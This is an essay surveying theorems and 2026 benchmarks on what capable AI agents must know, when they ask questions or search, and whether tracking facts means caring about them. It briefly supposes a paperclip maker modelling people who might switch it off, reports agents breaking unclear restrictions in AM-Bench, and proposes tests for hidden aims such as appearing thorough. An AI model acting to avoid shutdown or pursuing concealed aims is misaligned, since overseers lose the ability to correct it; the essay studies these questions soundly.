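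*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent can hide what it knows by choosing at random only if it performs fairly poorly. An agent that flips a fair coin between two incompatible options always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. If δ is below one half, the agent has to favor the better option whenever the difference is large enough, so an observer can again estimate P. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomize. With a P of 0.5, a δ of 0.1 and a goal depth of 201, the largest possible error is about 0.08 instead of 0.05.

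Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose a perfect agent can choose between getting one clip on its first pull and getting none on several pulls in a row. If P is 0.3, it should prefer three failures in a row (probability 0.34) but not four (probability 0.24). These two choices show that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

His other extension, to agents that cannot see the exact state, is harder to interpret. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can wander at random until it happens to take the right action in the right state, with no penalty for taking a long time, and it may not notice that it has achieved the goal. It only has to make the correct choice at the start, which requires knowing P.

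Cifuentes points out that this result depends on defining goals in terms of the real states. If the goals were about what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same would not need to know P. The result therefore gives little reason to think that an agent must know hidden facts that never affect what it can observe. Cifuentes also suggests that the theorem might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

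Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, defines success by what the agent can observe, and proves that an agent that does well on average must remember enough to distinguish two histories that often call for opposite, confident predictions. For example, suppose a machine looks the same every morning, but works 90% of the time if someone oiled it the night before and 10% of the time otherwise. The two cases are equally common, and the agent has to predict whether the machine will work. If it cannot remember whether the machine was oiled, it makes the same prediction in both cases and is right half the time. If it remembers, it is right 90% of the time.

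The agent in this example still doesn't have to know the 90% figure, because it would make the same predictions if the figure were 60%. Nayebi shows that simple yes-or-no bets may never reveal such probabilities, however well the agent chooses. The agent's choices reveal them when it has to compare the machine with lotteries whose odds are known. Similarly, an agent that has to weigh one plan against many others needs more precise knowledge than one that only has to predict what will probably happen.

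### How much competence is realistic

The theorem of Richens and colleagues needs only a small share of all possible goals, but those goals together test every transition in the environment, so the conclusion that the agent knows every transition is less surprising than it sounds. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent is competent everywhere. They prove that if an agent is suboptimal and chooses its actions without using memory, it will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. This can happen because small shortfalls accumulate. An agent that is 99% as likely as a perfect one to complete each stage of a plan is only 37% as likely to complete a hundred stages.

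Lu and colleagues think such an agent's world model is accurate only in parts. An agent shopping online, for example, may only need to log in, choose the right version of the product and submit the form, so it can succeed while being completely wrong about what the rest of the website does. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For short goals, this gives a tighter guarantee. With a P of 0.5, a δ of 0.1 and a goal depth of 11, the largest possible error is about 0.08, compared with 0.24 in the table above. However, their procedure checks the agent's answers against the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability.

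In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from work on robot arms. Some actions, such as picking up a red block, are useful whether the robot's job is to build a tower, clear the table or sort blocks by color. The researchers prove that a robot that can carry out such actions on request must have a partial world model, covering what those actions do in the situations where they work. In their experiments, planning with a partial model also earned higher rewards than planning with a full one, because the robot spent less of its search on actions that could not succeed.

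The word "general" can mislead, because an agent that handles a thousand goals might need to know nearly everything about its environment, or only a few things that all the goals depend on. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) says that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, even for an agent that must work in many places and on many tasks.

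### One goal in a changing world

An agent with a single goal may also need broad knowledge if its circumstances change. A thermostat keeps a room warm by turning on a heater when the temperature drops. Levine imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead. The thermostat would then make a cold room colder, because nothing in it represents what its signal does. An agent that could cope with any such rewiring would have to know how each part affects the others.

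Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem about an agent with one decision and one utility function. Someone changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or hiding it from the agent. The agent learns what changed and has to choose well without practice in the new situation. If it can do this for every such change to every variable, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility, including indirect influences and variables that the agent never observes. If the agent always chooses perfectly, the model is exact.

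Their proof also uses the point at which the agent switches between decisions. Suppose an agent treats simulated patients, and its utility is the number it cures. Treatment B cures half of all patients. Treatment A cures a fraction q of those with a bacterial infection and nobody else. The agent cannot see which patients have a bacterial infection, but a researcher sets the share who do, α, and tells the agent. Treatment A cures a share αq of all patients, so as the researcher raises α, a perfect agent switches from B to A when αq reaches 0.5. If it switches when α is 0.625, q must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. By making many changes of this kind and recording where the agent switches, the researcher can work out which variables affect which others, and how strongly.

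Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. The treatment may have cured some diseases and caused side effects, and the doctor cannot experiment on the patients to find out. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The doctor's goal is the same, but more facts are now relevant to it.

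The theorem has some exceptions. For example, a machine's age might affect how much its output varies from day to day without changing the average. A maker that only maximizes the expected number of clips would then have no use for the machine's age, and its choices would not reveal it. Richens and Everitt show that such cases require very particular numbers. A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes the agent can cope with changes to every variable. An agent that faces fewer kinds of change can get by with a less complete model. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not alter the parts of the environment that determine utility, such as a program's predictions. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) reports doing so.

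Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than generalizing to new goals. They draw this conclusion from cases like a furnace whose temperature and gauge reading always change together. An agent with many goals needs to know how its actions affect both, but not whether the furnace moves the gauge or the gauge controls the furnace. If someone jams the gauge, the agent needs to know that too.

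### Does usefulness favor accurate perception?

Cognitive scientists have had a related debate about whether evolution favors accurate perception. Natural selection rewards perceptions that help an animal survive and reproduce, and these may not have to be accurate. Hoffman (2009), in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, argued that they are usually inaccurate. He compared perception to a computer desktop, where a file's icon is useful but does not resemble anything on the disk.

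Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain the argument with the example of a frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty. If the frog can have only a few different perceptions of saltiness, it does best to see good pools as one kind and bad pools as another, because telling the freshest pools from the saltiest would use up some of those perceptions without helping it choose where to lay.

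Mark, Marion and Hoffman tested this idea in 2010 with simulated evolution. In simulations of this kind, each creature starts with a random way of perceiving the available resources and uses it to choose which to collect. Creatures that collect more are more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' perceptions with occasional mutations. After many generations, creatures that perceived payoffs had replaced all those that perceived the true quantities. In a later handbook chapter, Hoffman concludes that accurate perceptions generally lose to equally complex ones tuned to fitness.

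In 2021 Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and others supported this conclusion with a theorem. They compared a creature that acts on the most likely state of the world with one that acts on the expected payoff. As the number of possible perceptions grows, the second does better in nearly all cases. But besides seeking the truth, the first creature ignores every state except the most likely one, and this also handicaps it. Suppose the paperclip maker treated site B's ore as poor because that was 60% likely. It would value B at 20 clips and choose a site worth 90 instead, although B is worth 92 on average. A maker that kept its credence of 0.4 in rich ore would choose correctly, and its beliefs would be more accurate too. The theorem is therefore better evidence against ignoring uncertainty than against trying to perceive the world as it is.

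Mark and colleagues' simulations do not have this problem, but their creatures had only one kind of payoff. Berke and colleagues give the frog a second goal, finding fly larvae that live in fresh water. A frog whose perception is tuned to egg-laying cannot tell fresh pools from very salty ones, so it will often go hungry. A frog tuned to finding larvae cannot tell slightly salty pools from very salty ones, so it will often lay its eggs in the wrong pools. To do both well, the frog has to distinguish all three kinds of pool. In Berke and colleagues' simulations, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared as they added more independent goals.

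Hoffman and Manish Singh considered this possibility in 2012 and wrote that they saw no principled reason why having more goals should lead to accurate perception, though they left the question open. Berke and colleagues' answer relies on perception being largely inflexible. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, one line looks longer than another even to someone who has measured both and found them equal. If a frog could perceive pools one way when hungry and another when laying eggs, neither perception would have to be accurate, but its senses would still have to take in enough information to support both.

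Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argues that Hoffman's conclusion depends on an extremely impoverished picture of how agents get information. Agents often have to combine information from several sources before they can tell what is useful. In the example of the maker's two switches, a sensor on the left switch cannot signal which button is worth pressing, because that also depends on the right switch. It can help only by signaling which way the left switch is set, which is a fact about the world. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, add that a changing environment favors creatures whose perceptions are at least partly accurate. This fits Richens and Everitt's result, though the models are very different.

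These replies support accuracy only about things that affect some goal. If nothing the frog does depends on the color of the mud, adding more goals about salt will not lead it to perceive that color. The replies also do not settle Hoffman's more radical suggestion that space and time themselves may be part of the desktop, because an animal could distinguish everything it needs to and still represent it in a form that does not resemble the world.

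### One final goal and many subgoals

An agent with a single final goal can still need many kinds of facts. If it wants to make as many paperclips as possible over many years, it will need ore, electricity, machines, spare parts and somewhere to put the clips. Getting each of these is a subgoal with its own relevant facts. Bostrom argued that some of these subgoals would be useful for almost any final goal, so agents that want very different things may need much of the same knowledge.

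Although the maker has many subgoals, it chooses them itself, so it can avoid methods it does not understand. If it knows a lot about electric furnaces and nothing about coal ones, it can plan to use only electric furnaces. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem cannot do this, because they have to do well at whatever goal they are given.

Suppose the maker's plan has 10 stages with three possible methods at each, which makes 59,049 possible plans. If the stages do not affect one another, the maker only needs to know which method is most reliable at each stage. Like the agent concerned with immediate outcomes, it does not need the actual probabilities unless it has to decide whether the best plan is better than an alternative, such as buying finished clips. It also needs to know more if the stages affect one another, for example if a fast way of smelting makes the wire brittle.

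Its freedom to choose also depends on its surroundings. If the power company fails, the maker may have to learn about coal after all, perhaps too late. A maker that expects such disruptions has a reason to learn about alternatives before it needs them. The more kinds of disruption it has to survive, the closer it comes to the agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem. It would then need a causal model of whatever could affect its output, including people who might help it, compete with it or try to switch it off. Such a model would also be useful for other goals, since Richens and Everitt show that an agent can use an accurate causal model to find good decisions for any other utility function that depends on the same variables.

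Several facts that the maker could safely drop when it had one short job might now be worth keeping. The phase of the moon affects the tides, which matter if the maker ships clips from a shallow harbor. The name of the person who first measured iron's melting point might help it judge whether to trust that person's other measurements. The rival's favorite song could be useful if the maker has to win the rival over. But many facts remain irrelevant no matter how long the plan is. The maker has no reason to find out how many leaves fell in a particular forest a thousand years ago if the answer doesn't affect anything it can do or predict.

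We can therefore expect a capable AI with a narrow final goal to know a great deal about the world if it has to carry out long plans in changing conditions. It may still be unaware of some dangers to its goal, since even a very successful agent can miss rare events. If the AI works only in a stable factory and never has to plan far ahead, we cannot infer from its success that it has broad knowledge.

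An AI may also know far more than its goal requires because of how its developers trained it. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a set of simple tasks could in principle give an agent enough knowledge to generalize to any task in the same environment. Zhu notes that language models train on text describing an enormous range of events, actions and consequences. If a company trained such a model and only afterward gave it the job of making paperclips, the model might already know the rival's favorite song.

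## What present AI agents ask about and look up

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in training, by learning to predict text its developers chose. It does not decide which facts are worth learning at that stage, so the theory of rational ignorance predicts very little about what a newly trained model knows. The theory applies later, when the model is part of an agent with a task and chooses what to ask, what to look up, how much to compute and what to keep in its notes.

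What a model learned in training affects what is worth looking up. If the model has an 85% chance of answering a question correctly from memory and a 90% chance after a web search, the search adds only 5 percentage points. For a question about last week's news, the search might add 60 points.

Some agents are good at choosing when to search. Pathirage (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 400 multiple-choice questions, some about widely known facts and others about news that appeared after their training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on more than 90% of the news questions and about 1% of the familiar ones. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions and often declined to answer instead. The two selective models relied partly on explicit references to time. On news questions without those references, their score for searching when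 needed fell from about 0.72 to just under 0.6. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that chat agents are quite good at judging when they do not need to search.

### Planning with facts missing

Agents have more trouble noticing a gap in their knowledge when the task looks complete. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) tests this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and it can question an operator before it submits a plan. The operator, played by a person or a simulation, knows several facts about the day that the records omit.

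Tang and colleagues use an optimization program, called a solver, to calculate how much each hidden fact matters. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that has not asked about a fact has to choose a plan without knowing whether the fact holds. The fact's regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks:

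regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

Unlike the value of information, this measure uses no credences. It looks only at the worse of two cases.

In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. The records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but today it is 10:00. The best plan for an 11:40 return would miss the 10:00 deadline, so it risks a loss of 1. A plan that meets the 10:00 deadline is safer because it works in both cases, but it is 35.3% longer than necessary if the deadline is 11:40, so the regret is 0.353.

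Vehicle 2 also has a new deadline of 10:40. This deadline doesn't change the best plan, so its regret is zero. Tang and colleagues call a fact like this a twin because it sounds as important as a fact that changes the plan.

The operator also knows of a rule that limits rides to 25 minutes. For an agent that knows only the records, the rule's regret is zero, because one of the shortest plans already obeys it. Once the agent knows the other hidden facts, obeying the rule makes the best plan 14.1% longer, so its regret rises to 0.141. Like each of the paperclip maker's switches, the rule matters only in combination with something else. In contrast, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline falls from 0.353 to 0.007 once the agent knows the other facts. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate each fact's regret both ways and count the fact as relevant if either figure is above zero.

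A fact can also change the result a lot without changing the best plan. In a candy-blending task, an agent that knew everything except today's price of glucose syrup would expect a profit of $3,250 instead of the true $2,800. But the best blend is the same at either price, so the regret is zero.

The operator answers only specific questions. If the agent asks when vehicle 1 has to be back, the operator gives the deadline, but if it asks "Any other constraints?", it learns nothing. This prevents the agent from collecting every fact with one question, but it also makes the operator less helpful than many real colleagues. To make the simulated operator more realistic in other ways, Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the part. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of these people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for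 an ordinary simulated operator.

### What the agents found out

Tang and colleagues scored each agent's first plan, which it submitted before getting any feedback. They also ran every task with all the hidden facts supplied at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Loss when it had to ask | Loss with all facts supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
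| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it was given the facts, but when it had to ask for them, its first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% of the tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three models learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of their irrelevant twins, so their questions favored relevant facts only slightly. This preference disappeared on the 17 tasks in the larger of two groups of big problems, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

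Asking about a twin was not always a mistake, and even a perfectly rational agent would learn some twins. The solver uses vehicle 2's actual return deadline, 10:40, but the agent doesn't know the deadline before it asks. If the deadline could have been 9:30, the answer might have changed the plan, so the question had some value at that point.

The relevant facts that the agents missed are clearer evidence of failure. Ask2Decide does not penalize questions, although the operator can send at most 15 messages, so an agent with any doubt about its plan has little reason to stop asking before that limit. On the eight easiest tasks, each with four hidden facts, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 3.3 questions and still had a loss of 0.18.

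Each model attempted each task only once, so the small differences between relevant facts and twins are uncertain. The rise in loss when the agents had to ask is much too large to be due to chance. These four models were not the strongest available in November 2026, and three of them were "Flash" models, which developers design for speed and low cost.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including the stronger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks that involved using websites. A simulated user rephrased each request in the words of someone such as a retired person or a busy manager, and often left something out. With the rephrased requests, the agents met an average of 44% of the requirements, down from 69%. They could ask up to five questions per task, but they asked only 609 in 3,330 runs, and just 24% of these were about a requirement the user had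 omitted.

Better questions would have solved only part of the problem. Among the runs that scored lower after the rephrasing, 17% lost points solely because the user had never mentioned a requirement. In 60%, the agent acted on something the user had mentioned but got it wrong. Li and colleagues also forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, and its score on the rephrased requests went from 43% to 42%. Asking just any question is therefore not enough, but this test doesn't show how much a well-chosen one would help.

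Agents can easily miss a gap in their instructions when it concerns a restriction. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks, then ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and controls what it sees). When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that the agents completed fell by 57 percentage points. When a restriction was unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected all the restrictions fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have allowed them to finish some of the incomplete tasks but would not have prevented most of the violations. An agent without a clear goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, whereas one that doesn't know about a restriction, much like Friedman's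 voters, can finish without noticing that anything is missing.

### Supplying the rule, the probabilities or the decision

Three other papers from 2026 try to improve these choices, each leaving a different part of the reasoning to the model. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model only to assign probabilities to what the user might want and to predict how the user would answer each possible question. The researchers supply the payoffs, a penalty for each question and the decision rule. The agent calculates the value of each question, asks the best one if its value exceeds the penalty, and otherwise acts.

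Dong and colleagues tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old models by late 2026. In one test, the agent had to identify an animal from 100 possibilities for a reward of 1, or a disease from 15 for a reward of 10. Because a correct diagnosis earned more, an agent following the rule kept asking about the disease at levels of confidence where a fixed threshold would have stopped it. Across all tests, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task and penalty for asking. Models that were only told to ask when necessary did worse.

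The rule depends on the accuracy of the model's estimates. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it earned an average of 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it lost 0.96, while an agent that asked nothing broke even. An agent that asks only questions worth more than the penalty should not lose by asking, on average, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The rule also evaluates only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only together.

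In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), Ding, Tomlin and Durrett gave the model the relevant numbers and let it decide whether more information was worth getting. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, play a game with three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The model can guess at once or check a box first, but each check multiplies the final reward by a number γ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to guess as soon as the model's probability that one box holds the prize exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

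Suppose the credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is 0.4, the model should guess, because a guess is worth 0.5 and no plan that starts with a check can be worth more than 0.4. If γ is 0.8, it should check the first box and, if that is empty, the second. It will then know where the prize is, so this plan is worth

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.72.

Ding and colleagues always gave the model γ. When they also gave it the probabilities, it followed the best policy in 94% of games, compared with 23% when they did not. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since no player could reliably find the best policy without the probabilities. The model also needed to reason before answering. When it had the probabilities but answered without reasoning first, it followed the best policy in only 20% of games.

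Outside such games, somebody has to estimate the probabilities. Ding and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 factual questions, which it could answer from memory or, for a smaller reward, after retrieving a document. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. It could answer only 23% of the questions from memory, so it must have been overconfident. A simple correction, fitted to its answers on other questions, reduced the gap to 3 points. With the corrected figures, its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293, while always retrieving would have earned 0.213. The improvement is small given how bad the original estimates were, which suggests that the model was not relying much on its stated confidence.

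In a third task, the model had to write code to read a file without knowing its exact format. It could test one feature of the format or run its code and see what happened, and either action reduced its reward. Ding and colleagues trained one version on this reward by reinforcement learning. It learned to test first every time, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty. Another version, which also received estimated probabilities based on the file's name, adjusted to the penalties and earned a slightly higher reward, 0.268 against 0.259.

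In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) have a central controller, rather than the model, decide when to ask. Several agents work for one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question per period. Each agent lacks one requirement for its task. The controller, which knows all the relevant probabilities and costs, chooses whether the agent searches old records for the requirement, asks the person, or continues with other parts of its work.

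Let p be the probability that the records contain the requirement, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, this probability starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two. Suppose an agent has asked its question and has nothing else to do while the person is away. A successful search would make the answer and the rest of the wait unnecessary. If the answer counts as a loss of 1, each period of delay counts as a loss of 1 and the average wait is two periods, success would save 3. If a search counts as a loss of 0.1, another one is worthwhile as long as its probability of success exceeds 0.1/3, or about 0.033. That justifies a fifth search, at 0.043, but not a sixth, at 0.022.

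The best choice for one agent also depends on what the others need. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the person should answer agent A before agent B. If agent C joins with a requirement that is not in the records, the person should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. A will probably find its own answer by searching, leaving the person free to help C.

In 864 small simulated cases, the controller's costs averaged only 0.07% above the minimum. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks under the controller's direction. The model recognized all 91 search results that contained the requirement and rejected all 276 that did not. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the controller saved an average of 11% compared with a policy that ignored how the agents' questions delayed one another, but there were only ten such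 cases and the savings varied widely. The experiment shows that GPT-6.1 Sol could follow a good policy for asking questions, but it doesn't show whether the model could find such a policy itself.

### Searching after it has stopped helping

While the agents in Ask2Decide often stopped asking too soon, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found agents that kept searching too long. The researchers gave agents questions, up to eight steps, and a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. Wherever the researchers recorded the agents' judgments, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, yet most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one. When the researchers forced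 it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

The original instructions did not mention the step limit or say that the agent could answer from memory, so continuing might have been reasonable. Zhang and colleagues therefore added this information. Permission to answer from memory hardly changed the behavior of two of the three smallest models, and made the third answer early whether or not the tool was working. When told the limit, these models tended to answer on the last step. When the limit was doubled, they waited twice as long and gave no more correct answers. Stating a price for each search did not stop them from waiting either.

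Mistaken beliefs about the benefits of searching only partly explain why agents keep using a failing tool. Llama-3.1-8B reported at 595 points that answering immediately was more likely to succeed than continuing, but it answered at only 32 of them. These agents recognized the tool's failure but did not act on it. When Zhang and colleagues added software that left answering as the only option after five useless results, every model's performance with a failing tool improved. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly adjusted to the evidence without this software, and it still used all its steps on 45% of the questions where the software would have made it stop.

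*JET* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that answer questions about software projects. The researchers made each agent answer after every step and found that, on many questions, the agents kept exploring after their answers had stopped improving. But the agents could not know at the time that their answers would not improve, and some of the extra steps may have been sensible checks. More searching is also not a sign of a better agent. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the most accurate agent made a median of 14 searches per question and the least accurate made 33.

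Deciding whether to search can take more effort than it is worth. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) describes an agent that first answers a question twice without searching, and searches only if the two answers disagree. Compared with always searching, this saved 3,451 tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), but producing the two answers used 2,210. The agent also succeeded slightly less often. At one of the prices tested, it would have done better to search every time, and tokens would have had to be about three times as expensive for the check to be worthwhile.

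Agents can make opposite mistakes on the same task. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory's search for a good protein. Each agent could make 60 measurements, either to try new candidates or to re-test old ones. The readings were noisy, so a high one could be luck. On a computer-generated set of candidates, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements for re-tests. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94%, GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%. All five chose a worse final candidate than either strategy, although one of the strategies had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it afterward.

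Karim and Keon then investigated why three models re-tested so much. Giving them a running summary of the readings made little difference, so the models had not simply lost track of the readings. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three. The models had apparently re-tested because they could not think of enough new candidates, not because they overvalued certainty.

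### What could explain the gaps

Present AI agents behave most as the theory predicts when a question clearly calls for recent information, or when someone gives them the probabilities and prices. They follow it much less closely when they have to work out for themselves what information is missing or when to stop looking.

Poor estimates of value explain part of this. Qwen3-8B greatly overestimated its own knowledge, and the rule for asking questions lost money when Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the estimates. An agent also cannot estimate the value of a question it has not generated, which may be why agents missed so many relevant facts in Ask2Decide. But better estimates would not be enough for agents like those of Zhang and colleagues, which detected that their searches were failing and did not act on it.

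Training can help with both problems, though the details seem to matter. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that trains agents to ask questions according to their value. The trained agent asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague or clear. But Zhang and colleagues tested an agent trained specifically to search, and it still used all its steps on 45% of the questions when the tool was failing. Ding and colleagues rewarded their model for avoiding unnecessary costs, and it still learned a fixed habit. Commercial models may ask too little because their training rewards finished work more than good questions, but none of these experiments examined how such models are trained.

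There is less evidence that the agents were pursuing goals other than the assigned ones. GPT-6.1 Sol often left some of the free questions in Ask2Decide unasked, though a model that valued information for its own sake should have used them. Huang and colleagues found that how often agents asked for clarification varied more with the harness than with the model, which would be surprising if the cause were a stable goal inside the model. Qwen3-8B played the box game almost perfectly once it had the probabilities, as expected if it was trying to win.

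A model could still have a narrower aim, such as appearing thorough or not bothering the user, that affects its behavior only in some situations. To look for such an aim, researchers could give a strong model accurate probabilities and prices in a realistic task and first confirm that it can calculate the best policy. If it then kept asking too much or too little, poor estimates would no longer be a good explanation. A fixed habit from training might still explain the behavior, so the researchers would also have to check whether the model acted differently when the supposed aim required it.

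## Whether tracking facts amounts to caring about them

Suppose developers corrected these habits, so that an AI agent asked every question worth asking and no others. Many people would say that such an agent cares about facts. Their reasoning might go like this:

1. A capable agent tracks the facts its goal depends on.
2. Anything that spends effort to get facts right cares about them.
3. Therefore, a capable agent cares about facts.

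The theorems about long plans and changing environments support the claim that a capable agent tracks many of the facts relevant to its goals, although it may miss or ignore some. Tracking does not always take effort. A simple thermostat tracks the temperature with a metal strip that bends as it warms. But an agent that commissions surveys and checks its instruments spends effort on accuracy, so the argument mostly depends on whether that effort shows that the agent cares about the facts.

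### Four things that caring could mean

"Caring about facts" could just mean tracking them. It could also mean wanting accuracy as a means to something else, as the paperclip maker does when it gives up 2 clips for a survey worth 22.4. In a stronger sense, it could mean valuing truth for its own sake, so that the agent wants to know things even when the knowledge is useless. Or it could mean caring about what the facts concern. A torturer and a nurse may both know exactly how much pain someone is in, but only the nurse minds. People can also care about something and avoid the truth about it, for example by leaving a relative's test results unopened.

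It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these an agent is doing. For example, three versions of the paperclip maker might differ only in their utility functions. The plain maker's utility is the number of clips it makes. The curious maker adds 5 to that number for each fact it knows about forests, and the kind maker subtracts 50 from it for each worker who gets hurt. All three would pay for the survey, and all three would keep track of injuries if an injured worker lowered production. An observer who saw only how much they knew about their factories could not tell them apart.

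### How to tell them apart

We can test whether a maker minds injuries or only tracks them by offering it a guard rail that would prevent one. Suppose an injury lowers production by 30 clips. Preventing it is worth 30 clips to the plain maker, which only tracks injuries, and 80 to the kind maker, which also values avoiding the injury itself at 50 clips. Both will install the rail if it uses up 20 clips, but only the kind maker will if it uses up 40.

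A useful false belief can reveal whether an agent values truth for its own sake. Suppose a drill core has shown that the ore at site B is rich. A rival can read the maker's memory, and will claim site A if the maker is nearly certain that the ore at site B is poor, and site B otherwise. The maker will get site A and 100 clips if it keeps its true belief, but site B and 200 clips if it replaces that belief with the false one. The plain maker should therefore rewrite its memory, unless the false belief will lead to a bigger loss later.

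An agent that values truth might also accept this offer, if 100 clips matter more to it than one true belief. The observer should try smaller gains. The curious maker would refuse to give up a true belief about forests for 4 clips but would do it for 6. A refusal can also have a practical motive, because one false belief may lead to others. The test works best when someone offers the agent clips directly for holding a false belief that could not affect anything else it does.

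People cannot usually adopt a belief just because it would be useful. In *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, Thomas Kelly (2002) gives the example of an athlete who would perform better if she were optimistic. If she has overwhelming evidence that she will do badly, it is rational for her to be pessimistic, even though this hurts her chances. Kelly accepts that it can be rational to cause oneself to hold an irrational belief, perhaps by spending time with people who hold it, but he denies that this makes the belief itself rational. Some philosophers, including Richard Foley, think that a belief's usefulness can sometimes make it rational all things considered.

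Kelly also points out that someone can favor useful beliefs without believing anything against the evidence. Suppose a manager would like to believe that her 20 projects are going well. Her credence is 0.9 for ten of them and 0.3 for the other ten, and visiting a project would settle the question. If she visits only the ten doubtful ones, she can expect to find three going well, which leaves her with 13 comforting beliefs. If she visited all 20, she could expect only 12, because on average one of the promising projects would be going badly. She might still refuse every offer of a false belief, so an observer also has to look at which questions she investigates.

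In another of Kelly's examples, a sleepless parent phones to check that a child has arrived safely. The parent wants to believe that the child is safe, but most parents would presumably refuse a pill that produced this belief whatever had happened, because they care about the child and want the belief only if it is true.

An agent that wants accuracy only as a means should stop learning once it has no decisions left. Suppose an agent has made its last decision and its operators will shut it down in an hour. It has a reason to spend that hour reading about forests only if it is curious. Continued learning is harder to interpret if the agent might still have something to decide. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep counting them without being curious, because a recount might reveal a mistake that it could still correct.

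Finally, an observer can offer the agent a fact that has no bearing on its goal, such as how many leaves fell in a particular forest a thousand years ago. The curious maker would trade up to 5 clips for this fact, and the plain maker would trade none. An agent without curiosity might still trade something if it thought the fact could be useful, so the observer should first convince it that the fact has no use.

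### A thermostat, a spy, a scientist and a paperclip maker

Suppose a spy reports on a navy only for money, and a scientist studies a distant galaxy because she wants to understand it. The table compares them with a thermostat and the plain paperclip maker.

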